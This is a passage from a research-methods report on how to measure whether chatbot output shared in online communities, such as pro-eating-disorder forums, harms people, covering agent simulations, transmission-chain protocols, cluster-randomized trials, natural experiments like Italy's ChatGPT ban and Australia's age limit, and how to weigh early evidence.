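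Hashemi and Macy consider the growing similarity consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive rather than causal. Anything that affected the whole platform, such as trending topics or a change to the underlying model, could also have made connected agents more alike. A developer can better test for social influence by randomly assigning the starting posts, which an outside observer of Chirper.ai could not do.

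They did run one randomized test. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic material whether they would share it again, and prompted half of them to consider the possible harm first. The prompted agents were 43% less willing to share it. The test measured what the agents said they would do, so it isn't clear they would have posted less.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* tested four models on 2,160 simulated scenarios based on 18 real cases of harm, for a total of 157,054 turns. A fifth model judged whether each reply would make the user's situation better or worse, and rated about 37% of the classified replies as making it worse.

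The simulated users' messages followed clinical descriptions of how an illness develops, so the users deteriorated by design. The study can show how models respond to someone who is getting worse, but not that the models' replies caused the decline. Like any single-conversation test, it also leaves out group effects. Agents on Chirper.ai do respond to each other, but none of them has an illness that could improve or worsen. A company could use the one-to-one design to find bad replies and a simulated community to study what happens to acceptable ones.

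Simulating one agent costs little, but the model calls add up. A hundred agents that each act ten times a day for 30 simulated days need 30,000 calls, and 16 copies of the simulation need 480,000. The typical mistake is to treat this volume as evidence about people. With enough runs, almost any difference between two replies becomes statistically significant, but the result applies only to the simulated agents.

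### Agents as evidence about people

Simulations are worth taking seriously because they can reproduce some patterns of human behavior and reveal effects that tests of single agents miss. Derex and colleagues report that many of the biases people show in transmission chains also appear when language models summarize the same material. On Chirper.ai, about 43% of follow links were mutual, in line with human networks. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) found that groups of agents could develop a shared bias even when the agents showed none individually.

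But agents that resemble people in one respect may not resemble them in another. Hashemi and Macy measured how strongly agents tended to follow others with similar politics, on a scale from 0 (politics has no effect on who follows whom) to 1 (agents follow only those who share their politics). The agents scored 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. On a separate measure of political polarization, the agents scored 0.78 and people scored between 0.33 and 0.42. A developer who relied on the agents would have underestimated how much people follow others with similar politics and overestimated how polarized they are.

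Models also retell stories differently from people. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, compared how 116 stories changed over three successive retellings by people and by an early version of ChatGPT. At each step, 55–60% of the words and concepts in people's versions were new. ChatGPT shortened each story once and then barely changed it. In one chain, the original story described a lonely man whose wife was often away, and people changed it to say she stayed away because the couple argued about politics. A group of people can invent a stricter version of "the plan" in the same way, but agents that mostly summarize might never do so.

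The chain experiments suggest another difference between simulated and real groups. In the triclosan study, every chain began with the same articles, but the messages grew less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first step, and 87% was missing by the tenth. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, texts that began with very different tones ended with nearly the same one. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, simulated groups will look more predictable than real ones.

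Safety training can also make simulations less realistic, because it teaches models to avoid harmful content. An agent playing someone with an eating disorder may be more cautious than a real person with the disorder, so a harmful reply could look harmless in the simulation.

The best way to check a simulation is to use it to predict the result of a human experiment before running the experiment. If it correctly predicts which of two replies keeps its warnings as people pass them along in several chains, a developer has some reason to trust it on a similar question. Until then, simulations are most useful for deciding which replies to test on people. A worrying simulation result is enough reason to run a human experiment, but developers shouldn't skip the experiment because a simulation was reassuring.

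### An ethical version

Researchers can use adult volunteers and a subject unrelated to food, weight or bodies to study how warnings disappear and norms form. Creating a pro-eating-disorder community to see whether a chatbot makes it worse would be unethical.

Screening should exclude people who have had an eating disorder or show signs of one, but it can't be the only protection. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 volunteers are at risk, and a short questionnaire identifies 40 of them and wrongly excludes 95 others. Ten people at risk would remain among the 865 who take part. The material therefore has to be harmless even to people the screening misses. The screening questions should be brief, and every volunteer should get the same information about sources of support, so that nobody can infer a diagnosis from being turned away.

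A good stand-in has a rule that people can make stricter and a qualification that they can drop. Houseplant care works for chains because a reply might recommend watering once a week, but only if the soil is dry. For parallel groups, the norm could be how many minutes a day people should spend tidying their desks. A group that decides on an hour will come to little harm.

The test should compare the model's current reply with one that the team expects to be safer, so that nobody receives a worse answer than the public would get anyway. One promising change is to build the qualification into the instruction. For example, "Water when the soil feels dry" is harder to separate from its condition than "Water weekly. Check the soil first", which loses its warning if someone deletes the second sentence.

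The same restrictions should apply to simulations. Agents could produce pro-eating-disorder posts without exposing volunteers, but staff would have to read the posts, and the text could leak.

Harmless stand-in topics, such as plant care, probably reproduce some causes of lost warnings better than others. People shorten long posts about plants and meals for much the same reasons. But someone with an eating disorder may remove the advice to see a doctor because she doesn't want to hear it, and a plant owner has no such motive. In that case, a test on plants would underestimate the loss. It could also overestimate the loss, since people may take a health warning more seriously than a warning about soil.

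Published experiments suggest that the effects of retelling depend on the content. Acerbi found that threats and disgusting details fared differently in retelling. Jagiello and Hills found that negativity grew in chains about nuclear energy but not in those about food additives. The percentage of warnings that survives in a plant experiment is therefore weak evidence of the percentage that would survive on an eating-disorder forum. If one of two replies keeps more of its warnings in the experiment, that ranking is more likely to carry over, especially if the same reply does better on several unrelated subjects.

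Results from parallel groups generalize less well. Volunteers who meet for a week to discuss their desks have no shared illness, no old friendships and nothing to lose by leaving. If a chatbot's suggestion becomes a norm even in such a group, that shows the mechanism works, but if it doesn't, the mechanism might still work among people who depend on each other for company.

### A sample protocol

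The protocol below tests whether building warnings into the instructions helps them survive. The sample size comes from the usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

chains per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the share of warnings that survive in a chain, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 0.35 and d is 0.15, the answer is 86, rounded up to 90 in the protocol. The value of s is a guess that a pilot should check.

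The team looks at the results twice. If it used the ordinary 5% threshold both times, the chance of a false alarm would be about 8%, so the protocol sets a much stricter threshold for the first look.

| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Question | After three people have passed on a reply, do more warnings survive if they are part of the instructions than if they come at the end? |
| Participants | Recruit adults fluent in the language of the study. Exclude anyone with a past eating disorder or a positive screening result. Obtain ethics approval and consent. |
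| Conditions | Assign each chain at random to the current reply or the safer one. Give both the same advice, the same four warnings and about 150 words. Use houseplants in half the chains and eye strain from screens in the other half. |
| Procedure | Show the text and ask the participant to write a post for an online group. Let them copy, cut or reword it. Have a member of staff read each post before the next person sees it. |
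| Main measure | Count the share of the four warnings that remain in the third post. Have two coders who don't know the condition score every post. |
| Other measures | Record how much of the main advice survives, any stricter rules that people add, and whether participants would really share the post. Ask 180 new readers, one per chain, how certain the final version sounds. |
| Sample | Run a pilot of 10 chains per condition and leave it out of the results. Then run up to 90 chains of three per condition, or 540 people. Treat each chain as one observation. |
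| Cost | Pay £1.20 for six minutes in a chain and £0.60 for reading a final version. With the pilot, payments come to about £830, before fees and staff time. |
| Stopping for results | Analyse the data after 45 chains per condition and stop if p is below 0.005. Otherwise continue to 90, use a threshold of 0.048, and stop whatever the result. |
| Stopping for safety | Close any chain in which a post mentions dieting, body weight or self-harm, and report how many closed in each condition. Pause the whole study if a participant reports distress that may be related to it, and resume only if the ethics committee agrees. |

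## Measuring effects in real communities after release

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. This works well when users don't affect each other, but members of an online group do. If half the members of a dieting forum get a chatbot with safer replies and the other half keep the current one, the two halves still read each other's posts.

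Suppose, using invented figures, that the average symptom score would be 2.2 if every member had the current version and 2.0 if every member had the safer one. Half of the improvement comes from members' own conversations and half from what they read in the forum. In an A/B test, everyone reads the same mixture of posts, half of them based on the safer replies, so everyone's score falls by 0.05. Members with the safer version gain another 0.1 from their own conversations, so they score 2.05 and the comparison group scores 2.15. The measured difference is 0.1, but switching the whole forum to the safer version would lower the average score by 0.2.

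Recruiting more members wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise. Shared posts can also make a difference look too large. If members with the safer version stopped posting strict plans and others posted more to fill the gap, the test itself would make the comparison group worse.

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) described this weakness of A/B tests and proposed assigning clusters of connected people instead of individuals. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, by using both at the same time to test changes meant to make people share more videos, such as a reordered sharing panel. The measured increase in shares was 7.8% when the team assigned individuals and 26.6% when it assigned clusters, which suggests that the choice of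 method can greatly affect the result.

Min and colleagues attribute the gap to people who receive a video and then send one back. In the individual test, many of those people were in the comparison group, so their extra shares reduced the difference between the groups. If the cluster estimate is right, the ordinary A/B test missed more than two-thirds of the effect. Sharing videos is very different from copying a meal plan, so the gap may not be the same size in a dieting forum.

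### Cluster randomization

In cluster randomization, every member of a community gets the same version of the chatbot. Researchers list the communities, measure members' symptoms, and pair communities of similar size and severity. They toss a coin to decide which community in each pair gets the safer version, then measure the same people again six months later. This gives the overall effect of switching a whole community to the safer version, including the effect on members who never open the chatbot.

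Pairing matters because there are far fewer communities than people. With ten communities, chance could easily put most of those used mainly by teenagers in the same arm. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) showed that cluster randomization can leave different kinds of users in the two arms, and proposed matching similar clusters before assigning them.

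A chatbot's developer rarely knows which forums its users belong to, so it can't easily give one forum's members a different version. The design is easiest to run when a platform has its own chatbot, or when the communities are schools or colleges. Otherwise, members would have to agree to link their chatbot accounts to the study.

The assumption most likely to fail is that communities don't influence each other, since many people belong to several. Researchers can separate communities as follows:

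1. Count how many members each pair of communities shares, and how often their members reply to each other.
2. Merge communities that overlap heavily and assign the merged community as one unit.
3. Place each person in the unit where they were most active before the study, and keep them there in the analysis even if they move.
4. Count the posts that cross between the two arms during the study.

Suppose a forum with 300 members and a chat group with 150 have 60 members in common. If a coin toss put the two communities in different arms, 40% of the chat group would be reading posts from both arms. Merging the communities solves this but leaves one fewer unit to randomize. Merging every pair with any overlap might leave a single community and nothing to compare it with. Second accounts are another problem, because researchers may not know that two accounts belong to the same person.

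Large platforms have to automate the separation. Min and colleagues mapped the connections among about 370 million Kuaishou users, using five kinds of relationship linked to sharing. Their software moved each user to the cluster where they had the strongest ties, with a penalty for joining a large cluster, and split any cluster that grew beyond 250,000 people. This produced 73,340 clusters averaging about 5,000 people each.

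Even so, only 44.7% of shares stayed inside a cluster. Min and colleagues also report that 90% of shares stayed within the same arm of the experiment, compared with 50% when they assigned individuals. But the 90% excludes shares with people outside the experiment, which covered only 2% of users. Most of the participants' contacts outside their own cluster therefore still had the old version, so even 26.6% may understate the effect of giving everyone the changes.

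Pro-eating-disorder communities may be easier to separate from other communities, since studies of Twitter found that their members interact mostly with each other. But this also makes it harder to divide one large community into several independent ones.

### Two-stage randomization

Cluster randomization can't show how much of an effect comes from a member's own use of the chatbot and how much from other people's. Two-stage randomization can:

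1. Assign communities at random to different levels of coverage, so that 0%, 30% or 60% of members get the safer version.
2. Within each community, choose at random which members get it.
3. Compare members within each community for the direct effect, and members without the safer version across communities for the spillover effect.

Comparing the two levels of coverage also shows whether spillover grows as more people get the safer version. If members without it improve as much at 30% coverage as at 60%, reaching a minority of the group may be enough.

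This design assumes that the share of members who get the safer version matters, but not which members they are. This could easily be false in a forum where a handful of people write most of the posts. Two communities could both have 30% coverage and differ greatly because the busiest members got the safer version in only one of them. To prevent this, researchers can identify the busiest members in advance and give the safer version to the same proportion of them in every community with the same coverage.

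### Staggered rollout

A company that plans to give everyone a safer version can draw lots to decide the order in which communities get it. With 80 communities, it might switch ten each month for eight months. Each month, researchers compare the communities that have switched with those still waiting. These comparisons estimate the overall effect on a community after one month, two months and so on.

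The main assumption is that the rollout doesn't affect communities that are still waiting. This becomes less plausible each month, as more of the posts that reach them come from communities that have already switched. Also, when the last communities switch, few or none are left for comparison, so the design measures short-term effects better than long-term ones.

A gradual effect can cause a further error. Suppose that a community's score falls by 0.1 in each of the first six months after it switches. If researchers compare a community in its first month with one in its third, both scores fall by 0.1 and the safer version appears to have no effect. Researchers should compare newly switched communities only with communities that have not yet switched.

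### Randomized encouragement

When a version is a setting that anyone can turn on, researchers can't control who uses it. They can still invite a random selection of communities to use it, then compare outcomes between all the invited communities, whether or not they accepted, and the uninvited ones. The invitation serves as an instrumental variable, as the gym lottery did in the earlier example.

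Suppose 40% of members use the safer setting in invited communities and 10% in the others, and the average symptom score is 0.03 lower in the invited communities. Dividing 0.03 by the difference in use, 0.30, gives an estimated reduction of 0.1 for members who used the setting because of the invitation.

This holds only if the invitation has no other effect on symptoms, and that assumption is the most likely to fail. An invitation that mentions eating disorders could itself prompt someone to see a doctor. Spillover is also a problem, because the calculation counts any improvement among members who read users' posts as improvement among the users. The undivided difference of 0.03 is safer to report because it measures the effect of inviting a whole community without assuming how that effect arose.

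Encouragement also requires many more people. If only 30% of members change what they use, the average effect is 30% as large as it would be if everyone did, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many people (1 / 0.3²).

### How many communities a study needs

A study needs about 1,570 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for transmission chains (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²). A difference of 0.1 is a reasonable target because the trial of a chatbot to prevent eating disorders found effects of about 0.2 among users, and the average effect across a whole community would probably be smaller.

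That number assumes that people's scores are independent. As with parallel groups, researchers have to account for similar scores within a community. Here they multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, which was the divisor in the earlier formula. With 200 people per community and a ρ (the intraclass correlation) of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The study therefore has to be about five times as large, with about 7,800 people, or 40 communities, in each arm.

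| People measured per community | Design effect | People per arm | Communities per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 3,100 | 63 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 7,800 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 32,900 | 33 |

If the intracluster correlation (ρ) is 0.02, researchers need at least 1,570 × 0.02 communities per arm, which rounds up to 32, however many people they measure in each. With 200 people per community, they need 40 communities per arm, and raising ρ to 0.05 increases that to 86. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ in a pilot before choosing a sample size.

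A good baseline measurement can reduce the number of people a study needs. If members' symptom scores before and after the study have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49) and roughly halves the required sample. Min and colleagues used this method to remove 94% of the variation in their estimate for one measure of how many users returned to the app. People's app habits are probably much steadier than their symptoms, so the reduction in health studies is likely to be smaller.

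### The ethical limit

As in tests before release, researchers should randomize only between the current version and one they expect to be safer. The new version can still backfire, for example if its guarded replies send people back to a forum for advice. An independent committee should therefore check symptom scores during the study and stop it if scores are worse with the new version. The study also affects members who never use the chatbot, because it changes what they read. Researchers should announce the study in each community, let members keep their data out of it, and give every community the better version afterwards.

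A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot doesn't show how much harm either one does compared with no chatbot. To estimate that, researchers need a natural experiment, in which someone other than the researchers changes who has access.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual method for a natural experiment is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in a place where access changed, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar place where it didn't. Suppose that one country suspends a chatbot and its neighbour doesn't. (The scores are invented.)

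| | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the suspension | 2.30 | 2.20 | −0.10 |
| Neighbouring country | 2.10 | 2.06 | −0.04 |

The estimated effect is −0.10 − (−0.04) = −0.06. Without the neighbour as a comparison, researchers would have attributed the full 0.10 drop to the suspension. The countries don't need to start at the same level, because the method compares changes.

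The comparison between the two countries assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the suspension their scores would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the scores moved together for several months beforehand, or apply the same method to an outcome the chatbot shouldn't affect, such as broken bones. If the suspension seems to reduce broken bones, something else differs between the countries.

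Whether two trends are parallel can also depend on how researchers measure change. Suppose that strict dieting rises from 10% to 15% of members in one forum and from 20% to 28% in another. The second forum has the larger rise in percentage points (8 compared with 5) but the smaller proportional rise (40% compared with 50%). A researcher could conclude that an event in the second forum made dieting more common or less common, depending on the measure. This risk is greatest when the groups' starting rates are far apart.

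Other changes made at the same time can also spoil the comparison. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, and Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect on 10 December. If Australian teenagers' symptoms changed that summer, a before-and-after study couldn't show which policy was responsible. Comparing them with teenagers in a country affected only by Character.AI's decision would help.

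### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known study of this kind is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), which used Facebook's early growth. Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to one American college after another, and students needed a college email address to join. The study combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. It compared changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed.

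Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the figure is an average over everyone at the college, including the roughly 15% who hadn't joined. This average is close to the overall effect that a cluster-randomized trial would measure, but it can't separate direct effects from spillover.

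The arrival of Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. Braghieri and colleagues link this to what people posted at the time. They ruled out changes in students' own drinking as an explanation for the decline in mental health. This evidence on normalization is useful because it comes from whole communities. It suggests that shared posts can change perceived norms without a matching change in behaviour.

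The estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero, but this is weak reassurance about today's platforms because early Facebook had no content feed or general photo sharing (Eckles, 2023, *thefacebook and mental health trends*).

Eckles also doubts the main result. Facebook opened first at Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at places like Harvard as at community colleges.

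Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the earliest group could hide a real effect, since its students had longer exposure and may have been more vulnerable. They also report no sign of diverging trends before Facebook arrived, and they separately compare students at the same college who had used it for different lengths of time. Eckles notes that the estimates before Facebook's arrival are too imprecise to rule out some divergence. The study is good evidence that a platform can affect a whole community's mental health, but the 0.085 estimate could be far from the true effect.

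### Suspensions, updates and closures

Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, which created a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. It acknowledges that the countries may have different mixes of developers, which could bias the result.

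People also found ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a sizable but short-lived fall in output, and attributes the recovery to Italians regaining access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports a jump in Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, on the first working day after the ban. It compares Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match Italy's earlier trend.

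These studies measured work rather than health. A similar suspension could show whether posts about AI-made meal plans became less common, but it would probably be too short to affect diagnoses. Because many people got around Italy's ban, researchers would estimate the effect of making the chatbot harder to reach, which is smaller than the effect of removing it. Even a study with thousands of Italian users covers only one suspension in one country, so another event in Italy that month could explain the result.

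Companies update their models often, but they usually give each update to everyone within days, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can compare communities that shared a lot of the chatbot's output before the update with communities that shared little. If the update made replies stricter, posts should change more in the heavy-sharing communities. But those communities may also be more interested in AI, and might react more strongly to a rival's release in the same week. Companies could make these studies easier by publishing the exact date of every update that affects health advice.

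Platforms sometimes close communities, as Reddit did in 2018 with one that Feldhege and colleagues studied. Researchers can then follow the former members and members of similar communities that stayed open. They have to look for the former members elsewhere, since a fall in posts on the old site may only mean that people moved. Platforms also tend to close a community when it is at its worst. Some members would probably have improved anyway, which would make the closure look more helpful than it was.

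Evidence is weaker when individuals choose the event for themselves. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, considered random assignment to companion chatbots impractical and unethical, so they studied 1,984 Reddit users who had written about their own Replika, a companion chatbot. They matched these users with three comparison groups: 5,849 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 users of voice assistants, and 6,770 people who hadn't posted about AI assistants.

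The researchers compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They used software to identify language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and this language increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group. For suicidal thoughts, the extra increase was between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the comparison group.

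Matching made the groups similar in their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. It can't account for whatever made someone turn to Replika at that moment, such as a bereavement or a breakup, and that event could also explain the later posts. Joining a Replika forum also gives people a new place to write about being lonely. The study is a reason to investigate companion chatbots further, but its evidence of harm is much weaker than evidence from a change in access that users didn't choose.

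### Australia's age limit

Australia's law requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Reddit to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. Its report *Early days, early insights* (2026) shows that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

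Perceptions changed more than use did. The share of children who thought that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Norms may really have changed, but the law had also received a lot of publicity, and some children may have become less willing to say that their friends were breaking the rules. The survey had no comparison group, and a government campaign about the law had started before the first round. eSafety considers it too early to judge whether the law is achieving its aims, partly because platforms had not yet checked the ages of many children.

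In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. Teenagers a few months under 16 should be much like those a few months over, except that the law applies only to the younger ones. Among 408 adolescents, the researchers found no clear jump in social media use at age 16.

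Spillover could hide an effect here too. A girl who has just turned 16 may have many friends who are 15, and if they lose their accounts she has less reason to log in. The law would then reduce use on both sides of the cut-off, and the comparison would miss it.

The study's other figures suggest a different conclusion. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A simple difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of 18 percentage points. But the groups are small, and older teenagers might have increased their use anyway, so neither result settles whether the law reduced use.

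More natural experiments may follow. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, note that Indonesia and Brazil have passed similar laws and that 12 US states have some form of restriction, although courts have blocked most of them. The states set different ages, from 14 in Florida to 18 in Utah. If more of these laws take effect, researchers could compare 15-year-olds in states where the law covers them with those in states where it doesn't.

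### What a null result can rule out

A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Barnes and colleagues planned for 450 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, or a change of 0.5 standard deviations in time spent. For changes of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, the chance was between 40% and 75%. So their result is evidence against a dramatic early fall in use, but not against a modest one. They describe the law's effects as apparently limited "although uncertain".

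The confidence interval shows what a null result rules out. Suppose a trial with 200 independent people in each arm finds that a chatbot worsened symptoms by 0.02 standard deviations. The 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.22. This result makes harm greater than 0.22 unlikely, but it is compatible with a harm or a benefit of 0.1. With 1,570 people per arm, the same estimate would have an interval of about −0.05 to 0.09, which would make harm of 0.1 unlikely as well. A company that reports "no significant effect" should therefore state before the trial how much harm it would consider important, and publish the interval with the result.

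Detecting an effect on diagnoses takes a far larger study than detecting one on symptom scores. At the rate in the Finnish cohort, an arm with 7,800 people would have about seven new eating-disorder diagnoses a year. Even if a chatbot doubled the rate, the difference between seven and 14 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 10% increase over one year would take about 1.8 million people per arm, before any allowance for clustering.

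Only national registers and large insurers have records on that many people. The Australian evaluation team plans to link its survey to Medicare and prescription records, according to eSafety. The first survey had 4,121 participants, among whom the Finnish rate would produce about four new diagnoses a year. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the study's protocol, estimates that the law will affect about 1,194,000 young people, among whom the same rate would produce about 1,060. These figures are rough because diagnosis rates differ by age and country, but they suggest that the linked survey can help explain changes in symptoms and treatment, while any estimate of the law's effect on diagnoses will have to come from whole-population records.

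Where no register exists, researchers can pool smaller studies. Ten trials with 200 people per arm would together give a slightly more precise estimate than one trial with 1,570 per arm. The researchers would need to use the same questionnaire, compare similar versions of a chatbot, and agree beforehand to publish every result. If they published only the striking results, pooling them would make the estimate look more precise but leave it biased.

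## Deciding what to do with the evidence

Large trials take years, and companies and regulators have to decide what to do before the results arrive. They need to know how strong the existing evidence is and which steps it can justify.

### Five grades of evidence

One workable scale has five grades, which roughly follow the chain from a model's reply to a change in behaviour.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it can support |
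|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing documented | People have posted a model's output, prompts or custom chatbots in a group | Closer monitoring, and new tests based on the posted material |
| 2. Exposure measured | How many people saw it, and roughly how many of them were vulnerable | Cheap, reversible changes, such as rewording replies or hiding a chatbot from search |
| 3. Norms shifted | Members' ideas of what is common or acceptable changed more than in similar groups | A staggered rollout of a safer version, or limits on sharing features |
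| 4. Behaviour changed | Symptoms, eating or help-seeking changed in the exposed groups | Suspending a feature for the people most at risk while a study runs |
| 5. Cause established | A randomized trial or a strong natural experiment attributes worse health to the model | Withdrawing the feature, if the harm outweighs the benefits |

The forum posts collected by the Center for Countering Digital Hate meet grade 1. Graphika's counts of chats with eating-disorder chatbots partly meet grade 2. On this scale, that evidence justifies closer monitoring and perhaps some easy changes.

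A grade measures confidence, not the size of the harm. A trial could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot worsens symptoms by a trivial amount, and withdrawing the chatbot would then be a mistake. Weak evidence can also justify a drastic step. The National Eating Disorders Association was right to switch off its chatbot, Tessa, after a few public complaints, since Tessa was doing the opposite of its job.

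Evidence for the grades doesn't have to arrive in order. Symptoms might rise in a group where nobody has found any shared output, and an evaluator should then record that gap instead of awarding grade 4. Not every experiment reaches grade 5. A transmission chain about houseplants can show that one reply loses its warnings faster than another, but it doesn't measure anyone's health.

### Missed harms and false alarms

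A decision-maker can make the mistake of leaving a real harm alone or of acting on a false alarm. Waiting for proof avoids acting on most false alarms, but it leaves more real harms unaddressed. Which mistake is worse depends on how much damage each would do.

Suppose that a company lets users publish custom chatbots, and that some of these encourage strict dieting. The company measures costs over the next six months in points, on a scale that counts both damaged health and lost help. If the harm is real, doing nothing costs 100 points. Hiding diet chatbots from the site's search would prevent 40 points of harm, but it would cost 2 points whether or not the harm is real, because some people would fail to find a helpful chatbot. Withdrawing all public chatbots would prevent 90 points of harm and cost 40. (The numbers are invented.) If p is the probability that the harm is real, the expected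 costs are:

| Option | Expected cost | If p = 10% | If p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100p | 10 | 80 |
| Hide from search | 60p + 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Withdraw | 10p + 40 | 41 | 48 |

If p is the probability that the harm is real, a step is better than waiting when p times the harm it would prevent is greater than the loss it would cause. Hiding the chatbots is better than waiting once p exceeds 2/40, or 5%. Withdrawing them is best only when p is above 76%. So a company that thinks the harm is probably not real can still have good reason to hide the chatbots, but not to withdraw them.

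The small step is also easy to undo. If a study later finds no harm, the company can restore the chatbots to search. Other steps only look reversible. A platform can reopen a forum it has closed, but the members may have left and their old posts may be gone.

The hardest part is choosing the points, because someone has to decide how many people losing a useful chatbot would be as bad as one person becoming ill. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their 2025 article in Science, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias suggest that panels could set the required level of evidence. The panels could include members of the public and people from the affected communities.

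### The case for waiting

Critics of precaution argue that it gives up the benefits of new technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes this as a prominent criticism, though the paper is more sympathetic to precaution. The calculation above counts lost benefits, but only for one step at a time. A company that took 50 such steps against 50 harms that turned out not to exist would lose 100 points, as much as the harm it originally feared.

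Early action can also cause harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is about much more powerful AI, points out that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Suppose hiding the chatbots might push users to a worse site, so that it is as likely to add 30 points of harm as to prevent 40. It would then prevent only five points on average, and p would have to exceed 40% instead of 5%. The DeepMind paper recommends deferring some risks until there is better evidence, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe.

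Experts who summarise the same field can disagree about what the evidence shows. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three high-profile reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how firmly they stated their conclusions. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that poor summaries can lead to policies that don't work or cause harm.

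On the other side, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to gather, especially if it delays transparency rules. Orben and Matias add that technology companies have used the slow pace of science to resist regulation. They want researchers to test safer designs while still investigating the harm, and would require less evidence to start testing if a company obstructs independent research. Obstruction doesn't make the harm more likely, so this rule makes more sense as an incentive to cooperate than as a way of weighing evidence.

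People who would act on early evidence and people who would wait for more disagree less than they seem to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes an article by 17 researchers on the opposing side, who ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". Hiding some chatbots from search for six months would hardly count as highly committal. Waiting makes most sense when a step is expensive or permanent and better evidence will arrive soon. A company can also act while it gathers evidence, by making an inexpensive change in a random half of communities and comparing them with the rest.

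### Restricted tags on Instagram

The best-known example of an intervention that went wrong is Instagram's decision to block searches for some pro-eating-disorder tags and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had changed the spelling of the restricted tags so that others could still find their posts, and the new spellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), adds that posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than those of the wider community.

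The full headline of that summary continues "It Makes It Worse", which overstates the evidence. People who bother to learn new spellings are probably the most committed members, and they might have been more active under any rules. The study also couldn't count people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up. It does show that the restriction was easy to evade, and that the people who evaded it gathered around more disturbing material.

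The researchers proposed leaving the tags searchable but first showing links to organisations that offer help, or having the search box suggest recovery-related terms. These are untested ideas for a future experiment.

Platforms still restrict tags. In June 2025 TikTok blocked a popular tag about extreme weight loss after pressure from European regulators, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that similar content was still plentiful. *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (Little, 2026) describes how TikTok's algorithm kept recommending pro-eating-disorder videos to an account run by Media Matters, a campaign group. One account can't show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness of blocking searches, since people also see videos they never searched for.

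### The cost of removing too much

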